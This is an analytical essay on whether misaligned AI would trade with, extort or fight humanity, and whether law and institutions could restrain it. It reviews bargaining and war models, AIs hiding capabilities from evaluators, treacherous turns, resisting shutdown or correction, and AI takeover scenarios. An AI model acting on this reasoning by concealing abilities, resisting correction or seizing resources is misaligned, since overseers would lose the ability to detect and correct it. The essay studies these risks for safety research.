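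Patience can even make the AI more likely to replace people. Suppose that getting rid of people destroys so much that the AI earns nothing in the first round, but its machines then earn 60 in every later round. Replacing people is worth 60δ / (1 − δ), and taxing them is worth 30 / (1 − δ). The AI will replace them if its δ is above 0.5, so in this case only a short-sighted AI lets people live.

Thompson's result therefore depends on human output staying more valuable than whatever could replace it. He defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power than producing zinc. But that doesn't address Smith's exception. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale economist's argument that human skills will be worth whatever the computing power needed to replicate them could earn elsewhere. On this view, average wages would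 be higher than they are now if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. But people also use land and energy, which an AI might want more than their work. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds an opposing model in which people lose the protection of trade once AI no longer depends on them and they can't impose large enough costs on it.

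Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its projects, and they could bribe it to stop. The greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But an AI that needs nothing from people may not want anything they have, however much they want to pay it.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

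An AI that would gain from trade may still be unable to trade if nobody has to keep a bargain with it. At present an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can take whatever it earns or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this arrangement pushes people and misaligned AIs toward conflict. In their model, each side can attack the other or ignore it, and attacks by people include switching the AI off or retraining it.

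| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. But if both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

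A legal right not to be shut down or reprogrammed wouldn't reliably help either. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it more than 1,000 for it to do better by obeying than by rebelling. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting the right as it grew more capable.

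Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from the most successful attack.

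This sum counts a deal far in the future as fully as one today. According to a footnote, discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that isn't true if the discount is large. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of about 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is 3,000, so no number of deals would be enough. The figures are only illustrative, and if each deal were worth 300, a δ of 0.95 would be enough. But the example shows that trade has to be fairly large compared with what the AI could seize.

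Even if both sides would do better under peace, each should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, would help show that people intend to cooperate. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a similar fragility in a model of AI agents that can divert their owners' computing power to a task of their own. Diversion makes honest work more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But it also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, which makes honest work less worthwhile. The model can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of misbehavior. Pinter's estimates suggest a low level for now, but they rest on figures obtained by asking AI models what was plausible.

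The new rights would give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them, but the rights would also let AIs build up wealth and perhaps power. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights delay the conflict, though they admit the delay could make it deadlier. They suggest legal duties to limit the danger, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. But their reply relies on their model, in which conflict is practically certain without the rights. If some of these AIs would have behaved well without them, for example because of their inhibitions, the rights would make those AIs more powerful without preventing any attack.

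The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which might beat humanity but would risk losing. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower people, because these may need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from a fight. They also accept that an AI short of energy would seize the power supply and let people starve. Still, they expect many AIs far more capable than people to remain moderate in power, partly because they think trade generally becomes more valuable to an AI as its capabilities improve.

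How much the AI gains from trade as it improves depends on what it gets better at. If the factory AI became 100 times better at making wire but no better at refining zinc, buying its 20 tonnes of zinc would save it nearly 5 hours instead of 3. If it became 100 times better at both, buying the zinc would save it less than two minutes, and a war would probably also be much less dangerous to it.

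## Why bargains between people and AI might fail

An AI and humanity might fail to reach a deal even if both would gain from one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the proposal to give AIs legal rights, argues that this danger is serious. Mohseni argues that there is also a serious danger of reaching a deal that leaves people worse off than they were before AI.

### Why rational parties fight

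War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by splitting it peacefully. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses a model by the political scientist James Fearon to examine why humans and AI might fail to agree on a split.

Suppose two sides want the same pot of resources, which counts as 1, and a war would destroy a fraction *d* of it. A side whose chance of winning is *p* can expect to get

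*p* × (1 − *d*)

by fighting. If an AI and humanity each have an even chance and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.4, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. Some such split exists whatever the odds, because the two sides' expectations add up to only 0.8.

The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no split can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between people and AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's odds of winning a war from its test scores, there has never been a war of this kind, and biological weapons may be useless against software. This uncertainty would not cause disagreement if both sides made the same mistakes, but an AI may read the evidence quite differently from people, people may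 be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools, and each side has reason to bluff.

Even two sides that agree about the odds may fight if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose people and an AI have a pot worth 1 to divide this year and another next year, and a war this year would destroy 20% of each and give the winner the rest of both. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and will have an 80% chance next year. If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war next year, so it won't settle for less, and people will get at most 0.36. Even if the AI gave them this year's whole pot, they would have only 1.36, so they attack.

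Both sides would have been better off if people had taken 1.5 over the two years and the AI 0.5. The AI could promise to accept that, but next year it would have no reason to keep its promise. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 50%, it would settle for 0.4 next year, and a peaceful deal could give people as much as 1.6. Sudden increases in power are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones, and Goldstein expects AI's power to increase suddenly, partly because AIs may improve themselves. He compares this danger with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming stronger.

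Some compromises would shift power between the two sides. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, and gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so neither side can safely make such concessions.

Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to contain. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting an obvious line, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, because each expects the other to respect it too. But an AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

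Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. People could measure AIs' abilities better, slow the growth of those abilities and trade more with AIs. They could also bring AIs into democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight one another. They could create clear lines by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by announcing which computing cluster they would destroy in return for an attack on each city. Some of these ideas conflict. An AI state might make a war easier to limit, but it would also help AIs organize one, whereas Goldstein elsewhere suggests building AIs with varied designs to make it hard for them to act together.

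In the example with two pots, people are the ones with a reason to strike first. An AI that foresees this has little to lose by attacking before they do, and may do so even if it would rather have traded. This supports the incentive premise, but it doesn't show that the AI would win. Goldstein's argument is about AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. He sets aside much stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing in a war against people.

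### Worse off than before

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) bases its case for giving AIs legal rights partly on Fearon's point that rational agents can usually find something better than war. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the alternative to war may be extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pandemic, then demand more once people had paid. As AIs came to need and fear people less, their terms would get worse, until they offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that extortion might happen, but that AIs would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed.

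In Mohseni's model, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI, since an AI might seize land and energy or outbid people for them. Both sides can therefore peacefully accept a deal that leaves people poorer than if they had never met the AI.

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The outcome depends on these quantities:

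- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its normal productivity that it would keep without people's help. It is 0 if the AI depends on them completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
- *x* is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- *m* is the share they need to keep working and to maintain their institutions and infrastructure.
- δ is the fraction of their earlier welfare that people would lose if the talks failed.
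- γ is what the AI would lose if the talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Suppose the AI gives no weight to people's welfare and a conflict would cost it nothing. If it gives people a share *a* that is at least *m*, it keeps 1 − *a* and uses it at full productivity. Without people it would have everything, but would produce only θ as much. It therefore gains from the deal only if *a* is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if *a* is more than *x*. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

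θ < 1 − max(*x*, *m*).

With *x* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, the limit is 0.8. An AI with a θ of 0.7 will give up any share of the resources below 30%, which is enough to cover the 20% that people need. An AI with a θ of 0.9 will only give up a share below 10%, so no deal can restore what people had. The AI's capability doesn't change this, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them.

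Comparative advantage doesn't remove this limit, because what people add must still be worth more to the AI than the resources they need. In this example, that requires a θ below 0.8.

Below the limit, people may still get a bad deal. Mohseni measures their welfare as 1 − e^(−*sa*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* was 1 and people had everything, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, they need only a fifth as much, which is where an *x* of 0.2 comes from. Now suppose the AI has almost all the bargaining power, and failed talks would cost people half their earlier welfare. It will give them only the 0.1 that keeps them working, and their welfare will be about 0.39, even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values and found that a share good for both sides existed in 62%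 of them, but that bargaining produced one in only 37%. (These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.)

People also have leverage if they can hurt the AI. If they can destroy a share γ of its output, the most it will give up rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. When the AI is fully independent, people can keep their old standard of living only if γ is greater than *x*, which here means being able to destroy more than 20% of its output. This protection weakens as the AI grows, unless people's ability to do damage grows with it. For example, 500 tonnes of paperclips is half the output of an AI that makes 1,000 tonnes, but only 5% of the output of one that makes 10,000.

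The leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if the talks failed. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the AI's computing supply. The elite stays above its old standard of living until θ passes 0.92, whether or not the AI cares about anyone. For everyone else to do the same, the AI must care about them a good deal even when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose in a conflict.

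### How close AI is to independence

Today's AI depends heavily on people. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants, that chips last only about five to seven years, and that much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in the heads of specialists around the world. But the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without people. In an Asterisk interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that if a plague killed everyone, such AIs could repair their own machines, keep the power plants running and mine what they needed to expand.

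Such AIs would have a θ of 1. In the example above, trade stops protecting people's standard of living at 0.8, and AI could reach that level while it still needed many human workers. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labor, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable AI is.

### How much the AI would have to care

When the AI no longer needs people and they can't hurt it, they keep their old standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures how much it cares with a weight α, between 0 and 1, that the AI puts on people's welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. The AI's capability κ is how much of its goal it achieves with one unit of resources, and *b* is people's welfare before AI.

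Leaving people the share *x* costs the AI κ*x* of its goal and gives people *b*. For the AI to gain by doing so, α*b* has to exceed (1 − α)κ*x*, which means that α has to exceed

κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*).

This is a minimum, and an AI with all the bargaining power has to care more. The table uses *x* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.63. Its last column shows the same minimum when human welfare is measured from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

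| Capability κ | Minimum weight on people | Weight required if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum weight on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Changing the units turns 0.97 into 0.24, so no single figure can measure how kind an AI has to be. Mohseni accepts this and claims only that the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units.

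That claim depends on the AI having an open-ended goal. If extra resources are always useful to the AI, and more so as it becomes more capable, it gives up more and more by leaving people their share. If the AI wants only to fill one order of paperclips, its gain from taking people's share soon stops growing. When Mohseni reran his combinations with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability, the proportion of cases that required a weight of 0.9 or more fell from 42% to none, though most still required some care.

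He adds that people may value the ability to correct an AI as well as consumption. Even an AI with a satiable goal may resist correction unless it cares about people to some degree. The more effective the correction would be, the more the AI has to lose, and so the more it has to care about people to accept it.

### Promises and hidden abilities

Mohseni finds the same problem with promises that Goldstein does, although in his model people respond by stopping AI development rather than going to war. Suppose the factory AI asks to automate the zinc mines and promises people 30% of the output. Once the mines run themselves, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. People who foresee this will refuse, even if a 30% share would have made both sides better off. If the AI could commit to keeping its promises, people would stop development only when no deal could benefit both sides.

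A moderate amount of care can make this worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people stop the AI needlessly in 65% of cases when α is 0 and 86% when it is 0.8. An AI that cares somewhat already treats people very well, so they have more to lose from a change. The problem disappears only when α is above about 0.995.

An AI might make its promise believable by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip AI that expects its programmers to switch it off. It rewrites its goal to give their wishes half the weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down. It then has a reason of its own to treat them well. But the programmers must be able to verify the change, and developers can't yet reliably read a large system's goals. The AI must also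 still care how others treat it. Miller and colleagues think an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably leave its goal alone, so such a bargain would have to happen while people still had leverage.

People also need to know when to stop an AI, and a highly capable AI may pretend to be weak. Suppose people would shut down any AI they knew was highly capable. If staying in operation is worth 100 to the AI, and evaluators have a 30% chance of catching it hiding its abilities, then hiding is worth 70, and the AI will hide unless hiding loses it at least that much in other ways. Mohseni proves that if highly capable AIs aren't too common, both aligned and misaligned ones will hide their abilities, so an AI that hides is no more likely to be misaligned than one that doesn't. He concludes that people shouldn't decide whether to stop an AI based on its capability alone.

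The proof assumes that aligned AIs also value staying in operation. If they were content to stop when people wanted them to, they would have no reason to hide anything, and concealment would be a warning sign after all.

### Objections to Mohseni

One objection is that growth will let an AI support people with a small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees that it may, and that the AI may then support people even if it cares about them less. But wealth alone gives an AI no reason to be generous, as Yudkowsky argued by pointing out that Bernard Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he has billions.

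But growth weakens the claim that the AI has to care almost perfectly. The minimum weight depends on κ*x*, the amount of its goal that the AI gives up by leaving people what they need. If the AI expands into space and its resources grow a thousandfold, while people's needs stay the same, κ rises from 10 to 10,000 but *x* falls from 0.2 to 0.0002, so the minimum weight is still 0.76. It rises only if the AI learns to get more out of each acre or kilowatt that people use, and better technology may also reduce how much land and power they need. Mohseni replies that people will always need some land, food and energy.

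Barnett objects that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers have almost no effect on most people's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them, though it would be easy. People often kill wild animals without meaning to, for instance by clearing forests, but Barnett expects AIs to treat us better because we can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance our own abilities. AIs may also adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each could one day be weaker than a newer AI.

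Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, then δ is zero and people keep their old standard of living, though the partnership ends. People do lose out if the AI wants their land or energy, even if it only outbids them. Barnett's example of hunter-gatherers fits this reply rather well, since they are so few today partly because farmers and states took most of their land. Barnett's point about norms is stronger, but a norm protects people only if AIs have reason to extend it to beings they will never become.

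Some people see examples in nature as reassurance that humans and AI could coexist. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Very unequal partners can also stay together for a long time, as our cells have with the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni answers that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Domestic animals depend on their owners in a similar way, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Avoidance and indifference can last even if the stronger side doesn't need the weaker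 one, provided it doesn't want what the weaker one has.

A better objection is that Mohseni assumes the most important step, which is that the AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. He proves only what happens if it becomes independent. He also assumes that its bargaining power will grow, that people will lose more from conflict, and that the AI will lose less relative to its output. These assumptions are plausible, but new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case θ might never reach the limit.

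### Mohseni and Thompson compared

Thompson's and Mohseni's conclusions sound opposite because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether the AI takes everything, and concludes that people lose everything only if punishment, flight and the AI's patience all fail. Mohseni asks whether people are as well off as before. A patient AI that taxes people forever and gives them nothing in return passes Thompson's test but could still fail Mohseni's.

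An AI's patience protects people in Thompson's games but weakens their position in Mohseni's model, where a patient AI has more bargaining power because it can hold out for better terms. Both effects could occur together, so that a patient AI keeps people alive and productive but gives them as little as it can.

The main disagreement is about whether people's work will stay valuable, as Thompson's result requires. If machines can do the same work for less, two of his three protections fail. A rival AI that also doesn't need people has no reason to attract them, and a patient AI does better by using the machines. Competition between AIs can raise people's share only to 1 − θ, which is zero when θ reaches 1. The third protection, the threat of punishment, would still work, but only while people could do damage that was large compared with what the AI produces.

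## Law and institutions as checks on a misaligned AI

The factory AI buys its zinc partly because a state with police and courts would punish it for stealing. According to the constraint premise, nothing of this kind would stop or deter a dangerous AI.

Most published arguments for catastrophe pay little attention to courts, regulators or property law. Some, including Bostrom's and Dung's, leave them out because they assume an AI stronger than any enforcer. Others in effect assume that law only delays an attack, as in the treacherous turn, where an AI obeys the law while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Carlsmith gives institutions a larger role, since he puts the probability that great damage would lead to total disempowerment at 40%, which leaves room for governments to respond. More recently, some researchers have argued that institutions will stop protecting people as AI takes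 over the work that people do in them.

Ignoring the law is reasonable when discussing an AI that could beat everyone else combined, but anyone who assumes such an AI is assuming the constraint premise as well as the capability premise, without arguing for either. Delaying a misaligned AI can also be valuable, because people can use the time to discover the misalignment and retrain it.

Law may stop even an AI that could eventually win a war, if the AI must commit crimes to prepare. Suppose it needs to take twenty illegal steps, such as stealing money or breaking into data centers, and each has a 10% chance of alerting authorities who can still switch it off. If these chances are independent, it gets through all twenty steps only 12% of the time. If the chance is 1% per step, it gets through 82% of the time. The protection depends heavily on how likely each crime is to be detected, and on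 whether the AI could reach the same position legally.

### A law that the powerful need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about giving AIs the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to move to. Emigrants would look for a place where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property, and few would study how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

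As long as robots are roughly as capable as people, Hanson wants them to be productive partners who settle disputes by a law that both sides accept. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, it doesn't much matter what they want. Once robots are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will need robots to respect their property, much as pensioners who retire abroad need the locals to respect theirs. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably for a long time if the law that protected them was also the one robots used to keep the peace among themselves.

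This works only if powerful agents need the law for their own sake. Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why she partly changed her mind. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. An AI that robs a person then faces a majority much stronger than itself.

The majority could still decide to rob the weak. Grace gives two reasons why this is difficult, neither of which depends on human kindness. One is that a plotter has to recruit a majority without anybody reporting the plot. Suppose there are 1,000 equally powerful agents, so the plotter needs 500 recruits. If each has just a 1% chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret less than 1% of the time. With only three agents, the plotter needs one recruit and the plot stays secret 99% of the time. (This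 assumes that recruits decide independently, which copies of a single AI might not do.)

The other reason is that a successful robbery sets a precedent. Suppose each member of the majority would gain 5 by joining in but has 100 of its own to lose. If the robbery creates a 10% chance that a member will be among the next victims, that member's expected loss is 10, so joining isn't worthwhile. If everyone regards the victims as a special case, the chance might be only 1%. The expected loss is then 1, and joining is worthwhile.

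Grace worries about a clear dividing line between people and AIs, because AIs could then expect one another's support against people without plotting, and robbing people would set little precedent for robbing AIs. She would prefer a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations that trade and form friendships with people, with one set of laws for everyone. Current law draws a very clear line, since it treats AIs as property.

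Grace accepts that law can't restrain an agent more powerful than everyone else combined. Law might still restrain a less powerful agent, even if no single enforcer is stronger, because a coalition can enforce it. But if AIs come to hold most of the power, people's safety will depend on whether AIs enforce the law against one another.

Powerful groups have also reserved legal protection for themselves. Slave-owning states enforced contracts between citizens for centuries while giving slaves almost no protection. Grace suspects that hated minorities usually fare much better with law than they would without it, though she hasn't looked into this extensively. Even if she is right, laws that AIs need for dealing with one another may do little to protect people.

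### What holds corporations back

Corporations are a useful comparison, and Grace rewrites the basic argument for AI catastrophe with them in place of AIs. Corporations pursue goals that don't match human welfare, such as maximizing revenue, and these could do great harm. They can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to take control of the future. They do cause real problems, but people and other organizations mostly keep those problems under control.

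Grace considers three possible explanations for why corporations are safe: they consist of people who can rein them in, they aren't smart enough to take over, or they aren't coherent enough. She doesn't choose between them, but argues that if one is correct, people making the argument about AI should say so and show that AI is different.

For law, the most important difference between corporations and a misaligned AI is that corporations depend on people. Employees can refuse orders, resign or go to the police, and courts can send managers to prison. A company staffed entirely by AIs would have no such employees, and the threat of prison would deter only the people who still owned or directed it. But corporations also need courts to enforce their contracts and a state that recognizes their ownership of their factories. An AI that got its resources by trade would need these too, at least until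 it could protect its property by force.

Institutions can fail to restrain an organization even when it consists of people. The East India Company employed people at every level, but it also had an army and conquered much of India. Its rule ended in 1858, when the British state took over. So the history of corporations gives some reason to trust institutions that are stronger than the organization they regulate, but much less reason to trust weaker ones.

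### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, much as they have with electricity and other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

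Some critics think the paperclip story ignores how organizations come to trust a machine. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. People would shut it down and redesign it long before they let such a system make important decisions. Financial controls and safety regulations would provide further protection.

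This is a good reason to expect people to catch an AI that is openly reckless. If it must pass through ten increasingly responsible jobs, each with an even chance of exposing the fault, only about one such AI in a thousand will get through. But an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to attack will pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine an AI's internal workings and use other AIs to help detect it. However, Anthropic's tests gave no warning of the break-ins by its models, which is a reason not to rely too much on these methods.

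Organizations may also be less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this prediction has not come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, as it once did in mining, meatpacking and steamboat travel. Regulation stopped this in those industries by making companies bear the costs of poor safety. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise took more risks and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Social media is a less encouraging case, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly.

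They leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate, deeper analysis. This is a large gap for anyone using their argument against the constraint premise, because courts and regulators ultimately rely on the state's ability to use force. An AI that controlled the state's weapons would be very hard to discipline.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a person who attacks others with AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. Neither does a misaligned AI that breaks into computers by itself, so slow adoption offers little protection against such an AI.

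Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find security flaws, and require better screening of synthetic biology orders. They prefer this to restricting powerful models, because they think similar models would become widely available within a few months even with restrictions. But they admit that resilience takes money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well.

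The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling it without aligning it. It also rejects the view that superintelligence is impossible or meaningless. The recent acceleration of AI research supports its position on the pace of progress, but is weaker evidence about how quickly organizations will hand over important decisions. If AI becomes far more capable than people who use AI tools, the case for relying on ordinary institutions is much weaker.

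### AIs that obey the law

Another proposal is to design AIs themselves to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents as competent as human experts at computer work will be increasingly able to do things that would be crimes if people did them. They want agents to refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) connects this proposal to the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another person has an independent duty to obey the law.

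The proposal matters especially for governments, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) therefore calls for officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power.

Designers would first have to decide which laws an AI should follow. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI's servers, its user and the people it affects may all be in different countries. Many crimes also depend on intent, a concept that may not suit an AI. At present AIs have no legal duties of their own, so one option is to design them to act as if the laws that bind people also bound them. Kolt and colleagues see this as a minimum standard that other safety methods would have to supplement.

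A common objection to governing AI by rules is that no set of rules can cover every situation, so a clever AI will find loopholes. In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Johnston (2023) agrees that a short, fixed list like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics wouldn't work, but replies that real law is vast and that legislators and courts keep changing it. This is a fair answer for loopholes that do limited damage, but it doesn't help if a loophole lets an AI take away people's power to change the law.

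A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out another difficulty, which is that engineers who can make an AI value obedience to the law could presumably give it other good values too. Law-following design is therefore a way of making an AI less misaligned, and it doesn't restrain an AI whose training has failed. It bears mostly on the incentive premise, because it would make the AI reluctant to gain power illegally.

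Law has advantages as a training target because it is public and detailed and, in a democracy, has some claim to legitimacy. But biased reasoning may lead an AI to bypass a law, as it led Claude Mythos 5 to bypass its inhibition against attacking real systems. An AI could also gain a lot of power while obeying every law, for instance by lobbying to change them.

### When institutions no longer need people

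*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could stop serving people even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need their labor. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter even more, though it is easy to overlook because no state or economy has ever done without human labor.

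A state that lives on taxes from its workers has reason to educate them and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that tax AI profits. Governments also have to avoid antagonizing their police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or allow others to overthrow the government. Officials and judges use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AIs did all this work, people would lose this influence. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AIs what laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant.

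Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Other institutions might not correct the problem either, because companies that profited from AI could use their money to influence the state, as tobacco companies did. The state could tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

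This is a serious problem for Hanson's comparison with retirement. A legislature that didn't need people might change the laws that protected their savings. Even if AIs respected everyone's property, they could outbid people for land and energy until necessities became unaffordable.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario every loss of influence leads to further losses, with no meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, long before it acts. Bank customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause major social conflict that slows or reverses its adoption.

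Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think AI surveillance and automated security forces could make protest much less effective. The outcome could therefore depend on timing. Strikes and protests are most effective while the economy still needs workers and the state still needs human police, but many people may not yet feel threatened then. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, though conflict wouldn't necessarily leave people in control.

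The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered North Sea oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people after a state becomes less dependent on taxing their work. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the constraint premise could become true gradually, even if today's institutions are strong enough to contain today's AIs. But in their scenario, people as a whole could lose control even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, so the scenario doesn't require misaligned AIs that choose to attack.

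### The state of regulation in late 2026

Existing AI regulation mostly binds the companies that develop or use AI. Kolt and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But the legal duties in both acts fall on developers.

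The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed some of the EU's main AI rules, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, the strongest measures are still proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out several of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

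A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was more limited. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show if the AI were hiding its intentions.

Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

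The table compares these measures with the ordinary defenses that an AI would meet if it acted on its own.

| Check | Position in December 2026 | Whom or what it acts on | Use against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Due to start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Companies that develop or use AI | May expose faults early, but can't restrain an AI that has escaped its owner's control |
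| Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | US proposal | Developers | May reveal the misalignment, unless the AI hides it |
| Government power to block training | US proposal | Developers | Could prevent the AI from existing, but not stop one that already does |
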